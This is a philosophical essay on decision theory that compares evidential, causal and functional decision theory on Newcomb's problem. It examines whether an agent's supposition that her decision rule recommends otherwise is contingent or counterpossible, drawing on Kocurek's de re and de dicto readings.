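# Supposing that one's own decision rule says otherwise: contingent and counterpossible readings in decision theory

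## Newcomb's problem and the question "What if my decision rule said otherwise?"

Decision theory studies how an agent with certain beliefs and goals should choose among the acts open to her. In its standard versions, she supposes that she performs each act in turn, works out how good the results would probably be, and compares the acts. In some more recent theories, she instead supposes that her own decision rule, the method by which she gets from beliefs and goals to a choice, recommends a certain act in the problem she faces, and works out what would follow. We can call this the policy supposition.

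Supposing that one's decision rule says otherwise can mean two things. A person may suppose that she is a different sort of person, which she could have been. Or, if her decision rule is a mathematical function, she may suppose that it gives a different output for the same input, which could not have been true, since that output is as fixed as the sum of two numbers. Philosophers disagree about which supposition is the right one to use, and the disagreement grew out of Newcomb's problem.

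### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version with a 99% reliable predictor. An agent stands in front of a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). The predictor put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that she would one-box. The predictor has now gone, and nothing she does will change what is in the box. She knows all this and cares only about money.

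Decision theorists calculate expected utility to determine what an agent should do. The utility of an outcome is a number for how much the agent values it, and the expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* gives the example of someone who wants to go for a walk and puts the chance of rain at 20%. A dry walk is worth 10 to her without an umbrella and 8 with one. A wet walk is worth −5 without an umbrella and 2 with one. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, and taking it has an expected utility of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, so she should leave it at home.

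That sum was easy because carrying an umbrella neither affects the weather nor provides evidence about it. In Newcomb's problem, the agent needs to know how probable it is that the opaque box is full *if* she takes one box, and how probable it is *if* she takes two. The two traditional theories interpret this "if" differently.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT) she uses ordinary conditional probabilities. The probability of a state S given an act A is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of A, so she has to leave each act some chance of happening. The expected utility of A is then

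EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S),

where the sum runs over the possible states. Let utility be the same as dollars, and let the predictor be right 99% of the time about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. Then:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

EDT therefore favours one-boxing by a wide margin. (Yudkowsky and Soares give the expected value of one-boxing as $999,000. This is presumably a slip, since they give $990,000 in the same calculation for their own theory, and it does not affect the recommendation.) By the same formula, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

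Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent counts only what her act would bring about. Her act does not affect the contents of the box, so the probability p that it is full is the same whichever act she considers. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, or p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore better by $1,000 for every value of p.

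Philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about whether to take one box or both. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the best-known arguments on each side. The argument for two-boxing supposes that a friend who wants the agent to do well has looked into the opaque box. Whatever the friend saw, he would advise her to take both boxes, so she may as well do that without hearing from him. The argument for one-boxing is that nearly everyone who took one box went home with a million, while nearly everyone who took both went home with a thousand, and it is hard to see why the agent should want to be in the poorer group. Two-boxers reply that people in business class are also richer than people in economy, but flying business class doesn't make anyone rich.

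### Two ways of supposing

The disagreement about "if" also arises outside Newcomb's problem. Schwarz illustrates it in the textbook with the German attempt to build nuclear weapons during the Second World War. If we suppose that the attempt in fact succeeded in 1944, we conclude that something, perhaps sabotage, stopped Hitler from using the weapons, since we know he never did. If we suppose instead that the attempt *had* succeeded in 1944, we conclude that he would probably have used them and that the war might have ended differently. The first supposition is indicative, which means that we add it to what we already believe and adjust the rest to fit. The second is subjunctive, which means that we imagine a world much like ours up to the relevant time, change it just enough for the supposed event to happen, and work out what would follow.

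Yudkowsky and Soares give a more everyday example. A sensible person can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we learn that she took the $1, we should guess that she had a good reason, such as that maybe somebody nearby is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she took the $100, taking the $1 instead would just have left her $99 poorer.

Conditioning represents indicative supposing mathematically. The agent revises her probabilities as she would on learning that the supposed proposition is true. Imaging is one common way to represent subjunctive supposing. The agent moves the probability of each possible situation to the situation or situations that would obtain if the proposition were true. David Lewis introduced probability images in 1976, and James Joyce used them to state CDT in 1999, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

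The table below applies both operations to the same beliefs. The agent starts undecided, with a probability of one half for each act, and the predictor is 99% accurate. The second column shows her beliefs, and the other two columns show the results of supposing that she takes one box.

| Situation | Before supposing | Conditioning on one-boxing | Imaging on one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box, box full | 49.5% | 99% | 50% |
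| Takes one box, box empty | 0.5% | 1% | 50% |
| Takes two boxes, box full | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Takes two boxes, box empty | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |

Conditioning on one-boxing removes the two-boxing rows and scales up the rest, whereas imaging moves the probability of each two-boxing row to a one-boxing row. The 0.5% on "two boxes, full" goes to "one box, full", the situation that differs from it only in her act and its effects, and the 49.5% on "two boxes, empty" goes to "one box, empty". The chance of a full box stays at 50%, so imaging gives an expected payoff of $500,000 for one-boxing and, by the same procedure, $501,000 for two-boxing. The result depends on which situation counts as the one that "would obtain". Causal decision theorists choose it by holding fixed whatever the act does not cause, including the past.

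Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a third operation, intervention, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It uses a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to those that depend directly on it. Intervening on a variable means setting its value directly and recalculating only the variables downstream. For example, someone who sees a barometer's needle fall should expect rain, but someone who pushes the needle down should not, because the arrow runs from the air pressure to the needle. In the causal graph for Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition has one arrow to her act and another to the prediction, and the prediction has an arrow to the box. Intervening on the act changes her winnings but not the contents of the box, which is the same result that imaging gave.

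A decision theory has to settle both how the agent supposes something and what she supposes. In both EDT and CDT she supposes that she performs an act, but the theories differ on how she supposes it. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* describes Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) in these terms. According to FDT, one should choose the output of one's decision function that would have the best results. In Kocurek's description, FDT uses imaging, as CDT does, but the agent images on a proposition about her decision algorithm rather than one about her act.

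### An act, a kind of agent, a function

There is more than one such proposition, though. Here are three things that the agent in front of the boxes might suppose:

- I take one box.
- I am an agent whose decision rule recommends taking one box.
- The function that I actually compute has "take one box" as its output for this problem.

A person's act, her rule and the function she computes are easy to confuse, because she normally does what her rule recommends, and her rule is whatever function she computes. But someone whose rule recommends taking one box might take both through a slip of the hand. The predictor may also have been able to study her rule yesterday, before she acted. Supposing a different rule may therefore bear on the prediction in a way that supposing a different act does not.

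The proposition about what kind of agent I am is contingent, which means it is true in some possible worlds and false in others. I might have been an agent who takes one box or an agent who takes two. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been, and a proposition that is true in every possible world is necessary. For example, it is contingent that it rained this morning, but necessary that 6288 + 1048 = 7336, a sum that Yudkowsky and Soares use as their example.

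The other feature is the word "I". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) begins with a story by the philosopher John Perry, who once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that it was him. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. What he came to believe was that *he* was making a mess, and only then did he stop and rearrange his cart. No description of the supermarket, however complete, would have told him that unless it also told him which of the people in it he was. A proposition of this sort, about who or where one is, is a centred proposition. It is true or false relative to a person in a world, so "I am a one-boxer" can be true for me and false for you though we live in the same world. ("I take one box" is centred too, for the same reason.)

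The proposition about the function, by contrast, could not have had a different truth value, because a mathematical function pairs each input with the same output in every possible world. Doubling takes 5 to 10 in every possible world, even though somebody could have used another function instead. Let the agent's *decision function* be the mathematical function that her deliberation computes, which takes beliefs, goals and observations to an act. If this function yields "take one box" in Newcomb's problem, then the supposition that it yields "take both boxes" is false in every possible world. A conditional that starts from such a supposition is a counterpossible, meaning that its "if" part could not have been true.

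The agent may still not know what the output is. Most people could not say offhand whether 6288 + 1048 is 7336 or 7346, even though the sum is necessarily 7336. Likewise, an agent's uncertainty about a function's output does not make that output contingent.

Whether "my decision function recommends two boxes" is contingent or impossible depends, then, on what "my decision function" picks out when we talk about other possible worlds. Saul Kripke introduced the term *rigid designator* for an expression that picks out the same thing in every possible world where that thing exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* (2006) uses "Hesperus", a name for Venus, as its standard example. "The brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky" also picks out Venus in the actual world, but it is not rigid, because it might have picked out Mars if cosmic dust had dimmed Venus. Some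 descriptions are rigid, however. "The successor of 2" picks out 3 in every world.

The same difference appears in whole sentences. "The number of planets might have been nine" is true if it means that there might have been nine planets, since another planet could have formed. It is absurd if it means that eight, which is in fact the number of planets, might have been nine. A reading is *de dicto* if the phrase picks out whatever fits it in the world we are considering, and *de re* if the sentence is about the thing the phrase actually picks out.

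"My decision function" has both readings. Read *de dicto*, it refers to whichever function I use in the world we are considering, and the function I use recommends two boxes in some worlds and one box in others. Read *de re*, it refers to the function I use in the actual world, and that function gives the same output for the same input in every world. Kocurek draws this distinction for "the agent's decision algorithm", using a rigid and a non-rigid symbol for it.

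### Where the dispute began

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, released their paper in October 2017 and revised it in 2018. Their agent asks, "What if this very decision process produced a different conclusion?" They state explicitly that the process is a fixed mathematical function and that the supposition is therefore a counterpossible.

Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and recommended revision and resubmission, but the editors rejected it. In December 2018 he published his objections on his blog. *On Functional Decision Theory* argues, among other things, that the paper slides between supposing that the agent performs an act and supposing that FDT recommends it. These suppositions differ greatly in blackmail cases. A rule that recommends refusing to pay is attractive because the blackmailer would probably make no threat, and the agent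 would then have nothing to refuse. Schwarz also did not see why the supposition had to be a mathematical falsehood, when a contingent one about what kind of agent one is seemed to be available.

An agent may ask what would follow if her decision rule recommended a different act. Should she suppose that she is a different kind of agent, which could have been true, or that the function she actually computes has a different output, which is impossible?

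## The supposition as a necessary falsehood: functional decision theory

In functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent suppose something impossible, that the function it actually computes has a different output. They distinguish this from asking "What if I used a different process to come to my decisions?", which is a question about a contingent matter. They considered a variant of FDT that asks the second question, but thought it would run into the same difficulty and dropped it.

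Their preference for the impossible question comes from their view of what connects a decision to a good prediction of it.

### Two calculators

Suppose two people on opposite sides of the globe each enter 6288 + 1048 into a calculator. The calculators may differ in design, and neither affects the other. Still, anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows it too, because both machines are computing the same sum, which has only one answer. Some doubt remains because a cosmic ray might have hit the circuitry.

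Yudkowsky and Soares think that an agent and a good predictor are related in much the same way. They say that the behaviour of two physical systems "subjunctively depends" on a function when both systems compute it. The clearest case is psychological twins who face the same choice in separate rooms. If one twin supposes that her decision function returns a certain act, she has to suppose that the other twin does that act too, because they share the same function.

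Causal dependence is a special case of this relation. A scribe in Paris who copies down whatever a calculator shows would have written something else if it had shown something else. Mere correlation is not enough. Suppose the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) apply the same test to Newcomb's problem. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, that the agent has blue eyes, and that she knows the predictor looks only at eye colour. The prediction does not depend on her decision function, so under FDT she should take both boxes.

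The definition fits twins better than it fits predictors. An ordinary predictor has, as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, an accurate mental representation of the agent's decision function, but she does not compute that function. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* the predictor is Death, who may look up the agent's whereabouts in an appointment book, and a book computes nothing. Levinstein and Soares hold that the entry still depends on the agent's decision function, as long as the book is reliable. But then the dependence no longer comes from "computing the same function". It rests on the claim that the entry would have been different if the function had returned something else, which is the kind of claim we were hoping to understand.

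Yudkowsky and Soares also explain the difference between FDT and causal decision theory (CDT) with Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. If the word "box" occurs twice on a page, there are two tokens of one type. A CDT agent intervenes on a token, her own act here and now, and leaves alone everything the act does not cause. An FDT agent intervenes on the type, so all instances of the decision change together, including the one in her twin's head. *Cheating Death in Damascus* summarizes this as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

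### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares turn this into a formula:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

The symbols mean the following:

- P is the agent's probability distribution. It covers ordinary matters, such as whether the box is full, and also the outputs of mathematical functions. It might include a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, with most of the probability on 7336.
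- G is a graph of what depends on what. Its arrows stand for logical and mathematical dependence as well as for causation.
- x is what the agent has observed. In the standard Newcomb's problem she observes nothing that matters, and we can leave x out.
- V is the utility of the outcome, and E(V | …) is its expected value under the supposition that follows the bar.
- do(…) is Pearl's intervention.

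So the agent takes each available act in turn. She sets the variable for her decision function's output to that act, follows the arrows to see what else changes, and works out the expected utility. Then she performs the act that came out best. (Yudkowsky and Soares actually prefer a version in which she chooses a whole policy, a function from possible observations to acts. They use the simpler version because the difference doesn't matter for the cases in their paper.)

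The formula for CDT is very similar, but it has the agent's physical act inside the do(…). A CDT agent also conditions on what she has seen, whereas an FDT agent uses it to pick the variable she intervenes on. For example, an FDT agent who has seen a full box sets the variable for what FDT returns to someone who has seen a full box.

"FDT(P, G, x)" has a different meaning on each side of the formula. On the left it stands for a value, the act that FDT returns. On the right it names a variable in the agent's model, and she can use the name without knowing the value, just as a pupil can write "let n be the answer to exercise 7" before solving the exercise. So the formula isn't circular, although it may seem that the agent can't find out what FDT returns unless she already knows.

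The variable belongs to the agent's model, but its name includes a description of that model, so the model has to contain a description of itself. Yudkowsky and Soares call this harmless as well. They cite the logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, published in 1938, which shows how to build data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves. Programmers use the same technique, called "quining", to write programs that print their own source code.

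This seems to be a good answer to the worry about circularity, but it doesn't help with the counterpossible. Someone may have a complete and accurate copy of a program that returns 5 and still have no idea what would follow if that program returned 4 on the same input.

The supposition is impossible because the inputs stay fixed. The agent supposes that this function, given exactly these inputs, returns a different act from the one it actually returns, which could not have happened. She could have had other beliefs or goals, she could have seen something else, or her hand could have slipped, but she supposes none of these. So when she compares two acts, one of her suppositions is necessarily true and the other is necessarily false, and she may not know which is which when she starts deliberating.

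A case from *Cheating Death in Damascus* shows how strict this is. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Some people have a brain lesion that makes them more likely to shoot and makes their hands tremble, so that they miss. A causal decision theorist can draw an arrow from the lesion to the act, but a functional decision theorist can't draw one from the lesion to the output of FDT, because no lesion can change what a deterministic function returns for a given input. The lesion can only affect whether the agent does what FDT recommends. Levinstein and Soares conclude that the usual description of the case leaves out information that FDT requires.

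The same goes for anything else that could have been otherwise. A person's predisposition to take one box has causes, such as her upbringing, but a function's output has no causes, so nothing contingent can be upstream of it in the graph.

### Fiona takes one box

Yudkowsky and Soares call their FDT agent Fiona. In her graph for Newcomb's problem, the variable for FDT's output has one arrow to her act and another to the prediction. The prediction has an arrow to the opaque box, and her winnings depend on the box and on her act. She makes two calculations:

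- She sets the output to "one box". She then certainly takes one box, and the chance that it is full is 99%. The expected value is $990,000.
- She sets the output to "two boxes". She then certainly takes both, and the chance that the opaque box is full is 1%. The expected value is $11,000.

So Fiona takes one box. The figures are the same as under evidential decision theory (EDT), but an EDT agent conditions on her act. If she is certain that she will take both boxes, she can't condition on taking one, and she ends up taking both. Fiona can still set the variable to either value, however improbable she thinks that value is.

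She needs to be able to do this because she will soon be nearly certain of what she is going to do. Fiona can follow the calculation and see that FDT returns "one box", so she should be about 99% confident that the opaque box is full. Why doesn't she then change her mind and take both boxes?

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that to imagine taking both boxes, Fiona has to imagine that FDT returns "two boxes" for her inputs. The prediction depends on the same function, so in the situation she imagines, the opaque box is probably empty. They compare this to saying that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, elliptic curves, which are central to its proof, would have different properties.

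This answer is consistent, but it works only if Fiona can draw definite conclusions from a supposition that she is nearly certain is false and that, if false, could not have been true.

### A graph in place of a definition

Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked a general method for drawing such conclusions. They describe an operator called "true", which would take any logical or mathematical sentence and revise the agent's probabilities to represent a scenario in which that sentence is true. One could use it to work out how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. (Both are unproved claims about prime numbers.) For each act a, an FDT agent would apply the operator to the sentence "FDT returns a for these inputs", and then compare the results.

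They say that it isn't clear how to define the "true" operator, but that they can do without it. CDT needs a causal graph as an input, so they let FDT take a graph too, one that also shows how changing a logical variable would affect everything else. Given this graph, the do operator can replace the "true" operator. In Newcomb's problem this works smoothly, and the arithmetic involves nothing impossible.

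But the graph still relies on counterpossibles. An arrow from FDT's output to the prediction amounts to the claim that the prediction would be different if FDT returned something else. The difficult question is whether that claim is true, and whoever draws the arrow has already assumed an answer.

CDT's graph also contains answers to "what if" questions, but Pearl explained how to find them from observation and experiment. To find out whether the barometer's needle affects the weather, we can push the needle and see. But nobody can make a function return a different value and see what else changes. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their formula therefore "rests on shakier philosophical foundations" than the one for CDT. They describe the lack of a method for finding the arrows as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and are not sure that any method within Pearl's framework will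 work.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, had already described why the graph is hard to draw. They were working on updateless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT in which the agent also considers different outputs of her own algorithm. Drawing the graph requires recognising which physical processes implement the algorithm, even if one of them is written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. The graph must also represent processes that are not exact copies. If an opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, the graph should show that his act depends partly on her algorithm and partly on chance.

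Another question is how far a change spreads. If the agent's algorithm returns a different act, any algorithm that explicitly refers to that algorithm will be affected. The effect on an algorithm that merely tends to agree with it, or that relies on a rough model of the agent, is much less clear. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic fail when a deterministic algorithm returns something it does not return, and how this affects other logical statements. They add that these questions may not be meaningful.

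In a note to the later paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares make some progress by letting the agent be unsure which graph is right. She works out the expected utility under each graph and weights each result by how probable she thinks that graph is. This is more realistic, but she still needs some basis for those probabilities.

They also point out that she can infer part of the graph from her conditional probabilities. In the blue-eyes case, her choice is correlated with the prediction, but the correlation disappears once she conditions on her eye colour, which suggests that there should be no arrow between the two. A correlation that remains after she has accounted for everything she can think of may still be due to something she has overlooked.

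Kocurek suggests that artificial agents might learn by trial and error which graphs lead to the highest utility in typical situations. He adds that it would be more satisfactory to have an account of how an agent should judge the probability of a counterpossible. A graph that worked well in training might be useful, but we still wouldn't know from its success why its arrows are right, or whether they will still be right in a new kind of problem.

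One possible response is that this asks too much of the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the situations Fiona imagines as tools, like notes on scratch paper, and do not claim that there are impossible worlds for her to inspect. They say that any way of imagining these situations will do as long as she changes all and only the things that subjunctively depend on her decision function. The theory then needs fewer metaphysical assumptions, but Fiona still has to know what to change, and this condition doesn't help someone who doesn't already know which things subjunctively depend on her decision function.

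### Do mathematicians already reason this way?

Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning the "main drawback" of FDT relative to CDT. But they consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because people seem to do this kind of reasoning already. For example, nobody has proved or disproved the twin prime conjecture, according to which there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Either the conjecture or its negation is presumably impossible, yet mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from each.

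The trouble with this defence is that the mathematicians don't know which of the two is impossible. Suppose a mathematician thinks there is a 5% chance the conjecture is false. She can then condition on its being false, which means asking what she would believe if she learned that it was. Once she has seen a proof and is certain the conjecture is true, she can no longer do this, because she gives its being false a probability of zero.

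Fiona is in much the same position as the mathematician who has seen the proof. She is almost certain that FDT returns "one box". If she were completely certain, conditioning on "two boxes" would be undefined. If she has a little doubt left, the result of conditioning depends entirely on the unlikely scenarios in which she has made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a footnote that they have no definition of conditional probability that works for false logical sentences.

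They might reply that Fiona doesn't know the output while she is still deliberating. That's true, and at that stage she resembles a mathematician with an open conjecture. But the reply doesn't seem to be enough, because Fiona must not change her mind when she sees how the calculation is coming out. In their explanation of why she doesn't, she supposes "two boxes" when she is already almost certain of "one box".

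Mathematicians seem to suppose open conjectures indicatively. Yudkowsky and Soares reject indicative supposition for acts, as in their example of the $1 and $100 bills. They mention an "evidential version of FDT" that would condition on the function's output, but it is not the theory in their paper. Some functional decision theorists hope to develop it.

Mathematicians do sometimes suppose things they know to be false, or are trying to prove false. Schwarz points to proofs by contradiction. To show that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one, accepts whatever follows, however absurd, and stops when she reaches a contradiction. If Fiona reasoned like this, she could conclude that the opaque box would be empty if FDT returned "two boxes", but she could equally conclude that it would contain a million, because anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, and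 so she would have no way to compare her options.

Soares and Fallenstein have an example that I think serves the defence better than the twin prime conjecture does.

If P = NP, then whenever a computer can check a solution to a problem quickly, a computer can also find one quickly. Most experts believe that P and NP are different, but it is easy to imagine how the encryption that protects the internet would fail if they were equal. Soares and Fallenstein say that this conditional seems to remain correct even after somebody proves that P and NP are different. We would then be supposing a known falsehood and drawing a definite conclusion from it. But they add that, in formal logic, every other conclusion follows from the falsehood just as well. So the example gives some reason to think that people can tell good counterpossibles from bad ones, but it doesn't give Fiona a rule for doing so.

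Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that FDT agents don't need to handle counterpossibles in general. They only need to answer questions such as how a predictor's prediction would change if FDT returned something else, and people are fairly good at noticing when others are predicting them and taking this into account. People plausibly do have this skill. But someone who thinks, "My sister wouldn't have asked me for money if I were less of a pushover," is imagining that she has a different character, which she could have had, rather than that a mathematical function has a different output. If people usually think about predictions this way, their skill at it is no evidence that they can reason about impossibilities.

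In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares raise the worry that FDT needs conditionals about logical impossibilities and reply, "This worry is correct." They do not repeat the claim that the difficulty is merely technical. They add that FDT needs an account of when two different algorithms are similar enough to vary together, since a predictor may be running only a decent approximation of the agent. MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) published an exchange about the paper in which Soares says that he and his colleagues know how to respect these dependencies in many simple cases but not yet in general. Levinstein and Soares conclude that FDT will remain underspecified until someone supplies the missing theory or finds a reformulation that doesn't need it.

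## The supposition as a contingent fact about what kind of agent one is

In a 2018 blog post, Schwarz had already suggested a way to avoid counterpossibles. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box in the present decision problem", and then suppose that she is the kind who takes both. These are centred propositions, and they are contingent because agents of each kind are possible.

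An agent who follows FDT may then have to suppose that she doesn't follow it. Schwarz doesn't see why that would matter. A careful driver can ask what would happen if she drove carelessly, and she is still a careful driver while she asks.

The proposal only works if "the kind of agent who takes one box" describes a disposition the agent has before she acts. If it just meant "I take one box", imaging on it would reduce to CDT.

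### What FDT holds fixed

Schwarz also thinks Yudkowsky and Soares chose a mathematical falsehood instead because they assume that an FDT agent is certain that she follows FDT, and remains certain of it under every supposition. She then can't suppose that her rule recommends something else by supposing that she has a different rule. She can only suppose that FDT itself recommends something else, which it can't do. Schwarz guesses that they have a reason for the assumption, but says they don't give it.

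Yudkowsky and Soares's description of Fiona supports this diagnosis. Her graph has a variable for what FDT returns but none for which decision theory she follows, so it can't represent the possibility that she follows CDT. They also say she can be nearly certain of taking one box because FDT agents obviously do so. That gives her a reason to be confident only if she knows she is an FDT agent.

In their smoking lesion problem, though, Fiona doesn't know which function she is computing. A lesion causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares give her two possible utility functions. With the lesion she values smoking at $1,000, and without it at −$1. She can't tell which utility function she has, so she may be computing FDT with a smoker's goals or with a non-smoker's goals. Her act depends on the outputs of both functions and on the lesion,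 which determines which output controls her body.

If she has the lesion, she intervenes on the output of the smoker's function in her calculation. Setting that output to "smoke" rather than "refrain" raises her expected utility by p × $1,000, where p is her probability of having the lesion.

So Yudkowsky and Soares can put a contingent fact about which function Fiona computes into the graph. They could have added a similar variable for whether she follows FDT at all. But the variable for her function only represents something she doesn't know. When she compares smoking with refraining, she still supposes that one fixed function returns different acts.

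### Two readings of one formula

Kocurek develops Schwarz's remark into an argument that most agents have no need for the counterpossible. He represents a decision situation Δ by a set of possible states, the agent's probabilities P, her options, and a utility function V. Her decision algorithm δ is a mathematical function that takes a situation and an option and returns a number, the option's expected value. The algorithm recommends the option with the highest number, and "argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a" means that this option is a. His version of FDT is then

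FDT(Δ, a) = Σ P(s ‖ argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a) × V(a, s),

where the sum runs over the states s and the double bar stands for imaging. To keep things simple, Kocurek treats P(s ‖ A) as the probability that s would obtain if A were true. The formula for CDT is the same except that the agent images on a, the act itself.

The last term, V(a, s), is the utility of doing a in state s. This is awkward in the blackmail cases that Schwarz discusses, where an agent whose rule recommends refusing will probably never get the chance to refuse, because nobody will blackmail them.

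Whether the supposition in the formula is possible depends on whether we read δ *de re* or *de dicto*. Suppose Nora uses a function f, which recommends one box in Newcomb's problem, but might have used another function, g, which recommends both. If we read δ *de re*, it always refers to f, which recommends one box in every possible world, so imaging on "δ recommends both boxes" cannot move her probability to any possible world.

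Kocurek writes δ̂ for the *de dicto* reading, and it refers in each world to whatever algorithm the agent uses there. When Nora images on "δ̂ recommends both boxes", her probability moves to worlds where she uses g or another function that recommends both boxes, and she supposes nothing impossible.

Yudkowsky and Soares and *Cheating Death in Damascus* use the rigid, *de re* reading. Kocurek thinks the *de dicto* reading arguably gives the verdicts they want in the standard cases. He also thinks it suits most agents better, because most of us can't tell by introspection which algorithm we use. If Nora doesn't know whether she uses f, it isn't clear why she should care what would happen if f returned something else. Her calculation has to account for her uncertainty, and he says only the *de dicto* reading allows this.

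Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that Nora can think about "this very decision process" without knowing which function it computes, just as someone who is lost can refer to the place where she is standing as "here". Their smoking lesion case also shows how an agent's uncertainty about her function can affect the numbers on a *de re* reading. Kocurek's claim therefore seems too strong as it stands. But Nora also has to work out what else would change if the function returned something else. For that she needs to know which other people or machines compute it, and she can't learn this just by referring to the process as "this".

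### When the readings coincide

Kocurek identifies a condition under which it makes no difference which reading the agent uses. Let Dicto be the proposition that argmaxₓ δ̂(Δ, x) = a, and let Re be the proposition that argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a. His condition, Counterfactual Robustness, is

P(δ̂ = δ ‖ Dicto) = P(δ̂ = δ ‖ Re) = 1.

The agent remains certain that she uses the algorithm she actually uses, whether she supposes that the algorithm she uses recommends a or that the algorithm she actually uses recommends a. This makes precise what Schwarz suspected FDT of holding fixed.

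Kocurek says that the two readings collapse into one if we add some modest assumptions, which he lists in a footnote:

- Imaging on a proposition yields a genuine probability function.
- Whatever the agent supposes becomes certain, so P(A ‖ A) = 1.
- If P(A ‖ B) = P(B ‖ A) = 1, then P(C ‖ A) = P(C ‖ B) for any proposition C.
- If it is certain under some supposition that two terms refer to the same thing, we can swap them without changing any probability under that supposition. (Kocurek notes that this may already follow from imaging yielding a probability function.)

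He leaves the derivation to the reader, but it is short:

1. The agent supposes Dicto, which becomes certain: P(Dicto ‖ Dicto) = 1.
2. By Counterfactual Robustness, it is also certain under this supposition that δ̂ = δ.
3. We can therefore replace δ̂ with δ. This turns Dicto into Re, so P(Re ‖ Dicto) = 1.
4. If she supposes Re instead, then Re is certain, and so is δ̂ = δ. Replacing δ with δ̂ gives P(Dicto ‖ Re) = 1.
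5. Dicto and Re are now each certain on the supposition of the other, so P(s ‖ Dicto) = P(s ‖ Re) for every state s.
6. Both versions of the formula multiply these probabilities by the same utilities V(a, s). Every option therefore has the same expected utility on both readings.

The *de re* supposition is still impossible despite this result. Say Nora satisfies the condition and supposes that the function she uses, whichever it is, recommends both boxes. That is true in some possible worlds, but in all of them she uses something other than f. Since she has to remain certain that she uses f, she must pass over these worlds and consider an impossible one. Kocurek notes that this violates Daniel Nolan's principle that every possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible world is.

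Certainty alone also doesn't satisfy the condition. A woman may be certain that her first language is English, but she won't remain certain of it when she supposes that she had grown up in Helsinki. Likewise, Nora may be certain that she uses f and still suppose that she had used g. Conditioning on anything to which she gives positive probability would preserve her certainty that she uses f. But FDT uses imaging or intervention, so it needs some further reason to hold this fact fixed.

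The *de re* formula can go badly wrong without that reason. Say that Nora would be so appalled if f recommended both boxes that she would certainly have used another function, one that recommends a single box. Say also that the prediction would follow whichever function she used and be right 99% of the time. When she supposes that f recommends both boxes, she should then be 99% confident that the opaque box is full. Kocurek's formula combines this with the utility of taking both boxes:

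0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000.

Taking one box is worth $990,000, so the formula recommends taking both. But she would take one box under this supposition, because she would no longer be using f. A supposition about f is relevant to her choice only if she would still act on f. The *de dicto* supposition doesn't have this problem, since it is about whichever function she would use.

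### Who satisfies the condition?

Kocurek thinks that people rarely satisfy Counterfactual Robustness, because they rarely know what their decision algorithm is. He allows for exceptions, such as somebody who learns their algorithm through years of therapy or invasive brain scans. Another is a decision theorist so convinced of a theory that she is certain she would use it whatever it recommended.

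The convinced theorist seems to me a better example than the patient. Nora could learn from brain scans that she uses f, but not that she would still have used it if it had recommended something else. Most people who accept a decision theory do so partly because of what it recommends. If FDT recommended burning one's savings, its followers would presumably look for another theory.

Kocurek thinks the condition may be more reasonable for artificial agents with access to their own source code, which are the agents FDT's developers originally had in mind. He also notes that advocates of FDT often discuss what FDT recommends, rather than what the agent's algorithm recommends, which suggests they are thinking of agents who know they use FDT. He concludes that these advocates do need an account of counterpossibles for such special cases.

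However, a program that can read its own code is like the patient with the brain scans. It can be certain which function it computes, but this fact is contingent because its programmers could have written something else. We would still need an argument for holding that fact fixed when the program considers a different recommendation.

### Three ways of being a different agent

If we don't hold it fixed, we have to say what changes instead. Imagine a program that applies CDT to every problem it receives, and so recommends both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Here are three ways in which it could have been different:

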